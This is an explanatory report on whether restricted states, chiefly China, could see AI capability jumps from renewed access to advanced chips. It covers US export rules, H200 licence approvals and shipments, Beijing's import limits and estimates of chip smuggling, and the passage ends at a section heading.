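# Capability jumps when restricted states regain access to advanced AI chips

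## What a capability jump would be and how to estimate one

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and a year later it extended the restrictions to a number of other countries. A restricted state is a country that such rules bar from buying the best chips. Its engineers keep finding ways to train better AI systems with the chips they have. If they then get a large supply of better chips (because the United States relaxes its rules, because smugglers evade them, or because the country's own factories improve), they could suddenly apply several years of accumulated techniques on much more hardware. A capability jump is an improvement in the state's best AI systems that is caused by this inflow of chips and is clearly faster than the previous trend. Nearly all the evidence on whether such jumps happen comes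 from China.

### Chips, training and the export controls

An AI system such as a chatbot is a very long list of numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, which means running huge quantities of text through the system and adjusting it as they go. Using the finished system to answer a question is called inference. Both consist of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time, so a processor that does them in parallel has a large advantage over an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research institute that collects data on AI, describes thousands of such chips working together in one data centre to develop a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that became famous in January 2025, reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls,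 and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank. That would keep 2,000 chips busy for about two months, even though V3 was famous for being cheap.

The American controls restrict chips by their specifications. Under the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it reached two thresholds together. The first was for processing speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives it as a score of 4,800, which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was for the speed of the chip's links to other chips, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000 with links of exactly 600, and its successor, the H100,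 scored about 15,800 with links of 900, so both fell under a presumption that officials would refuse a licence for China. Nvidia then slowed the links, left the processing speed above the limit, and legally sold the modified chips in China for a year as the A800 and H800. The October 2023 rule stopped those sales. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains, it dropped the link test, kept the processing limit and added a limit on processing speed per unit of chip area to prevent further workarounds. It also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Washington has since tightened the rules in some ways and loosened them in others. It has allowed sales of a later chip, the H200, a decision that Stratechery's *AI Chips* welcomed as effectively unwinding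 the earlier controls.

### The overhang argument

The case for expecting a jump rests on a simple product. Call the number of arithmetic operations that go into a training run its physical compute, C. Call the performance that a training method gets from a given amount of computation, relative to some reference method, its algorithmic efficiency, A. Effective compute is then

E = C × A

and a laboratory can raise it by using more or better chips or by finding better methods.

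Researchers measure changes in A with the compute-equivalent gain, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) defines as the computation an old method needs divided by the computation a new one needs to match its performance. One of the paper's examples is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and a transformer that did as well or better took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23. The paper uses a range of 20 to 50 because a second comparison in the same material gives a higher figure. For that task, a laboratory that switched from the old system to the transformer would gain as much as if it had about 23 times its existing hardware.

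Export controls limit physical compute (C) much more than algorithmic efficiency (A), because a laboratory can develop better methods on modest clusters or read about them in other people's papers. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic improvements have multiplied effective compute (E) by about 3 a year and growth in physical compute has multiplied it by about 4.6, for a combined 13.8. On those figures, the effective compute of a state with no new chips would still roughly triple each year. If the state then got new chips, all the efficiency gains it had accumulated would apply to them at once, because E is the product of A and C. A state's overhang is the capability its existing algorithms could deliver immediately if it had more compute.

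In a toy example, two countries start at the same level and both triple their algorithmic efficiency every year. The leading state also quadruples its compute every year, while the restricted state's compute stays constant until the end of the third year, when an inflow of chips multiplies it by 16.

| | Leading state: C × A = E | Restricted state: C × A = E | Leader's advantage in E |
|---|---|---|---|
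| Start | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 |
| Year 2 | 16 × 9 = 144 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 16 |
| Year 3, before the inflow | 64 × 27 = 1,728 | 1 × 27 = 27 | 64 |
| Year 3, after the inflow | 64 × 27 = 1,728 | 16 × 27 = 432 | 4 |

The restricted state goes from 27 to 432 in one step. At its old pace of tripling every year, that increase would have taken about two and a half years.

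If the same chips had arrived at the start, they would have taken the restricted state from 1 to 16, which is also a factor of 16. Three years of algorithmic research raise the level the state reaches (432 rather than 16), but the size of the jump, as a multiple, depends only on the size of the inflow relative to the compute the state already had. The exception is a method whose gain changes with the size of the training run.

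The toy model also exaggerates in two ways. First, real controls leak, and China has kept adding compute throughout. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China, counting chips made there, and 72% in the United States. That ratio is about 7, far below the toy model's 64, and a state with a larger stock gets a smaller multiple from the same shipment. Second, the toy model assumes equal algorithms. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, estimated that the best Chinese work needed about four times the computing power of the best international work for the same result, with a factor of two from model design and training and another two from data. With that handicap, a state that quadrupled its chips would only match a rival with a quarter as many. Liang's estimate predates the models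 that made DeepSeek famous, so the handicap may well be smaller today.

### What has to be true

The multiplication goes through only if four things hold, and the sections that follow test them in turn.

The chips have to arrive. A licence or a factory announcement adds nothing to C until somebody takes delivery.

For a jump to occur, a few developers have to hold the new chips. Suppose that in the toy example one laboratory owned the original unit of compute, and ten firms, including that laboratory, share the fifteen new units equally. The best-equipped laboratory then goes from 1 unit to 2.5, a gain smaller than a year of its ordinary algorithmic progress. This is a concern for China. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe an industry divided among dozens of developers, with a substantial share of its chips serving customers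 rather than training models. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* is a translation of an unofficial text that Liang has not confirmed. In it, he is reported as making the same complaint in 2026, that the United States has perhaps three companies building foundation models while China has far too many, which spreads resources thin.

The algorithms have to work at the larger size. A saving that engineers measured on a small cluster may shrink or grow in a run many times bigger.

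The state also has to put the chips to use quickly. Epoch AI warns that its shipments database, *AI Chip Sales*, counts chips on delivery and that they may take further time to come online in a data centre. Without enough electricity, they can sit in a warehouse. Delay matters because a jump is by definition faster than the old trend, which continues while the chips sit idle. If the toy state needed three years to bring its sixteenfold inflow into use at a steady rate, its effective compute would grow by a factor of about 7.6 a year instead of 3, which would still be a marked acceleration but hardly a jump.

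### Level, growth and gap

Arguments about relaxing controls often conflate three different results. The table shows one of them, a one-time rise in level. If no more chips arrive after the third year, the restricted state returns to growing threefold a year from its higher base, while the leader continues to grow twelvefold. The leader's advantage rises from 4 times to 16 times after one year and returns to 64 times after two.

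For the growth rate to stay higher after a first shipment, either chips must keep arriving in increasing numbers, so that C grows every year, or the better systems must speed up the research that raises A. In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang hopes for the second. He wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful first of all to DeepSeek, for building the model after it.

The gap to the leading state is a separate measure from the jump. In the toy example, the inflow cuts the restricted state's lag from about 20 months to about 7, measured by how long ago the leader had the same effective compute. But the gap can also narrow without a jump if the leader slows down. It can also widen after a jump, as with the slow absorber of the last section, which is growing at 7.6 a year, more than twice as fast as before, but is still falling further behind a leader growing at 12. The Institute for Progress,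 an American think tank, estimates that unrestricted exports of the H200 would shrink the US advantage to between 6.7 times and 1.2 times. To forecast a jump from this estimate of the gap, one also needs to know how much compute Chinese developers had before and how fast their systems were already improving.

### The disagreement over China

Some analysts think chips are the main thing Chinese laboratories lack, in which case supplying them would greatly increase the laboratories' capabilities. Liang said in the 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Chinese business news service Yicai saw minutes of DeepSeek's 2026 investor meeting, and Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes him attributing every difference in talent, model capabilities and applications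 to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with comparable results on about one-twentieth of their compute.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and a chief executive raising money has an incentive to say that his firm lacks only what money can buy. Ordinary progress would also explain part of the one-twentieth figure. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, matching a result that is 12 to 18 months old takes only a third to a fifth of the original compute. The remaining factor of 4 to 7 could reflect DeepSeek's own skill or the amount of American compute that goes to customers and other projects. According to the transcript, Liang himself attributes a large part of the gap to high-quality data annotation, whose pace depends more on time than on money or chips. CSIS makes a broader case for compute that does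 not rely on DeepSeek's word. It argues that laboratories that find a more efficient method typically use the saving to build a more capable model, so efficiency does not reduce their demand for chips.

Those who doubt a jump give several reasons. Blablová and Rahman focus on domestic supply. In July 2025 they reported that fewer than half the chips produced by SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's chips, worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC, and that developers found Huawei's software unstable and badly documented. They expected China to stay at least one generation behind in hardware. The 2026 minutes assess quality more favourably, rating Huawei's newest system as comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, but they also identify production capacity as the main constraint. A second reason is that Beijing urges Chinese companies to adopt domestic chips, so they may not buy American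 ones even if Washington relaxes its restrictions. A third is that companies may be slow to absorb the chips they get. These doubts are about how much C will rise and when, and are compatible with the formula E = C × A.

### Counting unlike chips

A shipment may mix several generations of Nvidia chips with Huawei's, so adding up an inflow requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. "Dense" means that the chip skips no zeros. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

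The main flaw of the H100-equivalent as a unit is that it ignores memory and networking. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and in a large training run it has to exchange results with thousands of other chips. If either step is slow, the processor waits. The Institute for Progress describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. That memory is also faster, but the H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because its processing speed is the same. The count therefore undervalues the H200 for inference on long documents, where memory speed matters most. The H800 also counts as one H100-equivalent, even though Nvidia deliberately slowed its links to other chips.

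By contrast, speed on paper tends to overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's speed on paper in 16-bit arithmetic, but it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, which Blablová and Rahman cite. Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy, and in November 2026 it introduced a separate index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips. On that index, the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by operations alone had grown 2.6-fold.

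## Counting chips sold under licence

When a government relaxes its chip controls, headlines tend to give a single number of chips "sold" or "cleared", which can be ten or more times too high. Chips sold under licence can be counted at five stages. An exporter requests licences for a number of chips, and its government approves part of the request. The exporter ships some of the approved chips, the importing state admits some of those, and the buyers install what they receive. Only installed chips add to a country's physical compute, but people quote the earlier numbers because they are easier to find.

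The US government has relaxed its chip export rules for China twice since 2025, once for Nvidia's H20 and once for the more powerful H200. Both times the Chinese government responded by discouraging or blocking the imports.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and made it weak enough to comply with the American limits. At first it needed no licence, so there were no requests or approvals to count, only shipments. Wang and Delach, two student analysts at CSET, write in *Acceleration or Autonomy* that the Trump administration halted H20 exports without warning in April 2025, which left Chinese firms that had built their systems around the chip exposed.

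The US government reversed the decision in July. That month the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Chinese state media warned that foreign chips might let outsiders spy on, track or shut down a system. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing, but in August *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how China could trust the company without convincing proof of security.

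The American reversal in July 2025 might have led analysts to raise their forecasts of Chinese compute, but Beijing was telling buyers to be wary at the same time. Chinese companies also had a practical reason not to plan around any American chip, because Washington had changed its policy twice in four months.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. AMD got the same permission for its MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the licensing terms on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this rule officials consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, if the chip scores below 21,000 on the processing measure from the 2022 controls and has a memory bandwidth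 below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores the same as the H100, so it qualifies easily.

The exporter also has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. It must explain how the Chinese buyer will screen remote users of the chips. Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of it in the United States.

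The volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers by then, it could export half a million. The rule counts processing performance rather than units, but the result is the same when comparing shipments of the same chip. The cap rises only when US customers buy more H200s, and they have less reason to do so now that Nvidia sells chips two generations newer. In 2026, every later stage was more restrictive than the cap, so forecasts that treat the cap as the size of the inflow overestimate it for that year.

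The US government collects its 25% payment as an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. A law firm's summary, Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), traces the duty to a separate presidential proclamation of 14 January. The payment is not in the rule, although some press reports put it there.

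By default, officials still refuse to license chips for a Chinese company's data centres outside China, and this restriction affects the figures below.

### Requested and approved

Export licence records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about one in four. The figures cover December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, break down the approvals for the largest buyers they name.

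| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent (games and messaging) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba (online retail and cloud) | 75,000 | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
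| Baidu (search) | 43,000 | none listed | 43,000 |

Seven of these approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, so officials seem to have capped each buyer's orders from each supplier. A cap like that makes a capability jump less likely because it spreads the chips across more buyers. Even if every licensed chip had arrived, ByteDance and Tencent would each have received only about 17% of the total, and a ride-hailing company would have received more than Alibaba, one of China's leading AI developers.

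The Russian-language report *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) also lists approvals of about 17,000 chips for three carmakers, which leaves some 270,000 for other buyers. According to the report, by 11 May officials had approved 21 of the 54 applications, returned nine without a decision and denied one, with 23 still under review. Five of the returned applications together covered more than 1.1 million Nvidia chips, which ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba's cloud business wanted for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If the 3.4 million total includes these chips, officials approved about 38% of those meant for China, rather than 25%.

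The number requested is the least useful of the five, because an application is not binding. Business Today reports that Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, and that officials granted Tencent's request in full. Yet J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an article with an automated byline, says Nvidia applied in December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, about three times what Tencent was cleared to buy from both suppliers. Both accounts could be right if Nvidia replaced the large application with a smaller one. In that case the 3.4 million would include chips that Nvidia was no longer asking to sell.

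### Shipped and admitted

No licensed chips shipped for months after Trump's announcement. A Commerce Department enforcement official said so to Congress in February (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026), and the tables of 11 May still list every approved licence as "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House committee that shipments had started. He called them "minimal" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026) and added that the quantity was so small that "it's trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

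Chinese officials were also deciding how many chips to let in. Early in 2026, according to Wang and Delach, Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, but the companies did not place orders. By July, Beijing planned to allow fewer. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, recounts an earlier story in the technology publication The Information. According to that story, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should use Chinese processors for inference where possible.

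Chinese officials approved the first imports in August, when they began deciding case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to an unnamed Reuters source. If "several" means between three and six, China had admitted 30,000 to 60,000 H200s, or roughly 3% to 7% of the number Washington had approved by May. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not answer Reuters's questions, so it is unknown how many of those chips are installed and running.

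The same Reuters report gives a much larger figure, from two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Kessler had counted deliveries to Hong Kong and the mainland together, so by his measure these chips would count as shipped even without that permission.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the licence records. At least 300,000 of the chips approved by May were AMD's, which leaves fewer than 580,000 for Nvidia. The stockpile would exceed all of Nvidia's approvals to that date, and nearly all of it would have had to arrive after Kessler's testimony in July. Officials did approve more buyers that month, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, so 600,000 is not impossible. But Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from such sales in the quarter to 25 October, which would pay for only about a tenth of the stockpile at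 the prices Reuters gives for a year earlier. Perhaps Nvidia still owns most of the chips and will record the revenue later. Until someone confirms the figure, it is safer to treat it as a rumour about how many chips could enter quickly if Beijing changed its mind.

The $2.4 billion is the best evidence that licensed shipments grew after the summer. According to Business Today, it made up about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, compared with less than 1% in the previous quarter. Financial Express (2026) notes that the figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, not just the H200, so H200 sales may have been lower.

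These shipments then stopped. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A week earlier, she had replaced Jensen Huang, the main advocate of selling to China. The day before her announcement, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

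Nvidia's halt in shipments to China probably had a limited effect. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said that China had already largely refused to accept delivery (The Vanguard USA, 2026). If he is right, resuming shipments would add few chips to China's stock unless Beijing also let them in.

Estimates of legal inflows based only on licence figures also miss products too weak to need this kind of licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, over 14 times the latest quarter's licensed Hopper sales. These are orders, so they are more comparable to the number of licensed chips requested than to the number shipped, and each card is less powerful than an H200.

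### Why Beijing held chips back

Chinese companies want more H200s than they are getting. By the end of October, a dealer in mainland China could ask more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing is keeping chips from its own AI industry at considerable cost.

Wang and Delach explain the policy by reading Chinese state media and commentary close to policymakers. Nobody in that debate denies that China is short of compute. Those who favour buying argue that Chinese firms have enough engineers and ideas, but that limited access to good chips slows training and restricts how widely companies can offer AI services. *Securities Times*, a financial newspaper, reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still preferred for training-heavy work.

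Opponents reply that the supply could stop at any time, and they usually cite the H20 as an example. *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not repair the distrust created by erratic American policy. Nvidia's unexplained halt 11 months later will have strengthened that argument.

They also worry about China's own chipmakers. Huawei and its domestic competitors need customers, both for revenue and to learn from large deployments what to fix. They get neither from a company that fills its data centre with H200s. Software prolongs the problem, because developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming tools. Each such program makes it harder to switch later to a domestic system such as Huawei's CANN. The suspicion of backdoors that began with the H20 now extends to the H200. Whether or not the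 suspicion is correct, it makes foreign chips hard to justify for sensitive uses.

Officials may have motives that they don't air in state media, such as keeping something to trade in negotiations with Washington. But the measures that Beijing has taken or considered fit the arguments made there well. It has considered making companies buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order, and Wang and Delach put its support for the local chip industry at as much as $70 billion. Allowing a limited number of H200s for training lets the leading laboratories use foreign chips where they need them most, while steering inference to Chinese processors protects the part of the domestic market where local chips are easiest to use.

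This last policy makes the small number of admitted chips somewhat more important than it looks. A shipment of 50,000 H200s would barely affect companies' best models if they spread the chips across all their work, but it could matter a good deal more if Beijing's guidance holds and the chips go mainly to training.

Beijing could also lift its import limits quickly. The case for protecting domestic chipmakers is strongest when they can't sell all the chips they make. If they are already selling everything they can produce, each H200 that Beijing refuses leaves China with less compute. How long the limits last therefore depends partly on how fast Chinese factories can expand.

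### The argument in Washington

The Commerce Department defends the sales as good for American industry. When the January rule came out, Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In Wang and Delach's summary, Huang and David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, argued that selling the H200, which is two generations old, lets the United States earn money while keeping its best chips, and that Chinese companies that build on Nvidia's hardware come to depend on its software. Huang also argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

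The critics think the controls were working and that the sales undo them. In a December 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) described Huawei's 910D chip as a step backwards from the 910C. It took this as a sign that Chinese factories could not make chips as good as the 910C in large numbers without illegally obtained parts from Taiwan. It also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the chip shortage had become severe enough for the Chinese government to ration the capacity of Huawei's foundry, SMIC. On this view, every H200 sold relieves a shortage that the United States worked hard to create. Opposition came from both parties, and in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

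The critics also used the licence records to question how carefully officials had checked the buyers. Mast said Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts, and his committee said the risk of diversion was rated low in every application. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

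McGuire's percentage needs correcting because it counts approvals, when almost none of those chips had shipped by the date of the records, and because it uses a later version of the Pentagon's list. Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not formally on the list when officials approved their licences. They had appeared on it briefly in February before the Pentagon withdrew it, and returned in June. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so the share approved for a company already listed was about 17%. That is still a lot for a programme whose conditions exclude military end users, though being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying.

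The two governments largely agree that the sales would make Chinese companies rely on Nvidia. American advocates of the sales want that reliance, and Beijing restricts imports to prevent it. The disagreement within Washington is more about what a Chinese company does when it cannot buy an H200. If it buys a Huawei chip instead, selling it the H200 takes a customer from Huawei and adds little to China's total compute. If no Huawei chip is available, the H200 adds its full compute to China's total. The rationing at SMIC suggests that for now most H200s would fall into the second case, which weakens Huang's argument about Chinese competitors and means that nearly every chip Beijing admits would contribute to a capability jump.

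## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Smuggled chips lack the paper trail that licensed chips leave at every stage, so analysts estimate the whole flow from the small part that investigators and journalists find. The results are large but very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. By comparison, Beijing had probably let in tens of thousands of H200s by November 2026.

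Epoch AI's estimate covers controlled chips physically moved into China. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow. To smuggle a chip, someone has to divert it from its declared buyer, and someone has to supply it to a user in China. Epoch AI estimates the volume separately at each step, and the two estimates should roughly agree because the same chips pass through both.

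### Starting from known cases

The diversion estimate begins with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative reporting. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that computing power.

Epoch AI then corrects the total in both directions. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, and some diverted chips never reach China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also takes roughly 20% off the whole list for inaccurate reporting. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the total falls from 282,000 to about 153,000.

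The upward correction is for smuggling that nobody has noticed. If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of the total, the total is four times what they found. Dividing 153,000 by different detection rates gives:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 50% | 310,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI makes this estimate more carefully with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the spread of results. The median is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The crude division gives nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

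There is little direct evidence about that rate. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, based partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60%, which would raise the lowest total in the table to about 255,000.) Epoch AI argues that detection should be easier than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier shipments too. That is reasonable, but we can't use it to determine whether the rate is 15% or 50%.

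A low detection rate also magnifies mistakes about the known cases, because at 25% each chip on the list counts as four. The estimate of 610,000 chips falls to about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and rises to about 790,000 if all its missing chips went to China.

### What the two largest cases have established

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is an American server maker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 for customers in China. They give a dollar value for deliveries to China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers arrived.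 That is about a fifth of the total, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents if the mix of chips was typical. Epoch AI lists 141,000 because it assumes a much larger share reached China, based on prosecutors' statement that most of the servers went there.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China or whether the others are guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it says an investigation led by its board found no evidence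 that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is weaker. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but the gap doesn't show where they went. American officials confirmed a criminal investigation on 16 November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, and added the company to a trade blacklist a week later. They had announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister saw no evidence that the company's hardware had left his country, and that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count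 its chips. Publishing that count would narrow Epoch AI's estimate more than most criminal trials could.

Restricted chips reached Chinese companies connected to Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. The New York Times matched serial numbers in Chinese filings to nearly 400 servers with H100, H200 or Blackwell chips, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. If each server holds eight chips, that is about 3,200 chips, or 6% of the missing 50,000. The total may well be higher, because such filings list only equipment that companies have used to secure financing.

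How those chips got there is less clear. Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Huang but no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted it, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. But the Wall Street Journal has reported that some of Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia went on to a Shanghai company in breach of American rules, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026).

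The Journal also linked Megaspeed to Li Ming, whom Singapore has charged with fraud. Epoch AI lists his alleged purchases separately from Megaspeed's, and lists another Singapore company, Aperia, separately from both. If these cases overlap, the list counts some chips twice, but removing Li Ming and Aperia would reduce its total by only about 6%.

A smaller case shows that attempted purchases can far exceed deliveries. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling after buying or trying to buy $160.8 million worth of chips. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch AI correctly counts only the 1,776 chips it believes arrived, less than 1% of its list.

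### Counting sellers

Chinese law doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so dealers advertise openly enough for reporters to find them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times counted nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

Epoch AI's dealer-based estimate for 2024 assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends 1.8 million, so the method can't be precise. The geometric means of the two ranges are roughly 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Some companies arrange their own imports without a dealer. Epoch AI thinks dealers handle about 82% of the flow, which raises the total to about 146,000 chips, not far from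 its full model's estimate of 169,000 for the year.

Sales listings can overstate the number of smuggled chips, because dealers may exaggerate their stock and two of them may offer the same shipment. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The report called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

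For both years together, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This partly checks the detection rate, since the number of dealers doesn't depend on how many smugglers investigators catch. If the true total is 700,000, the 153,000 from known cases would be about 22% of it, close to the 25% Epoch AI assumes.

### Combining the estimates and comparing them with others

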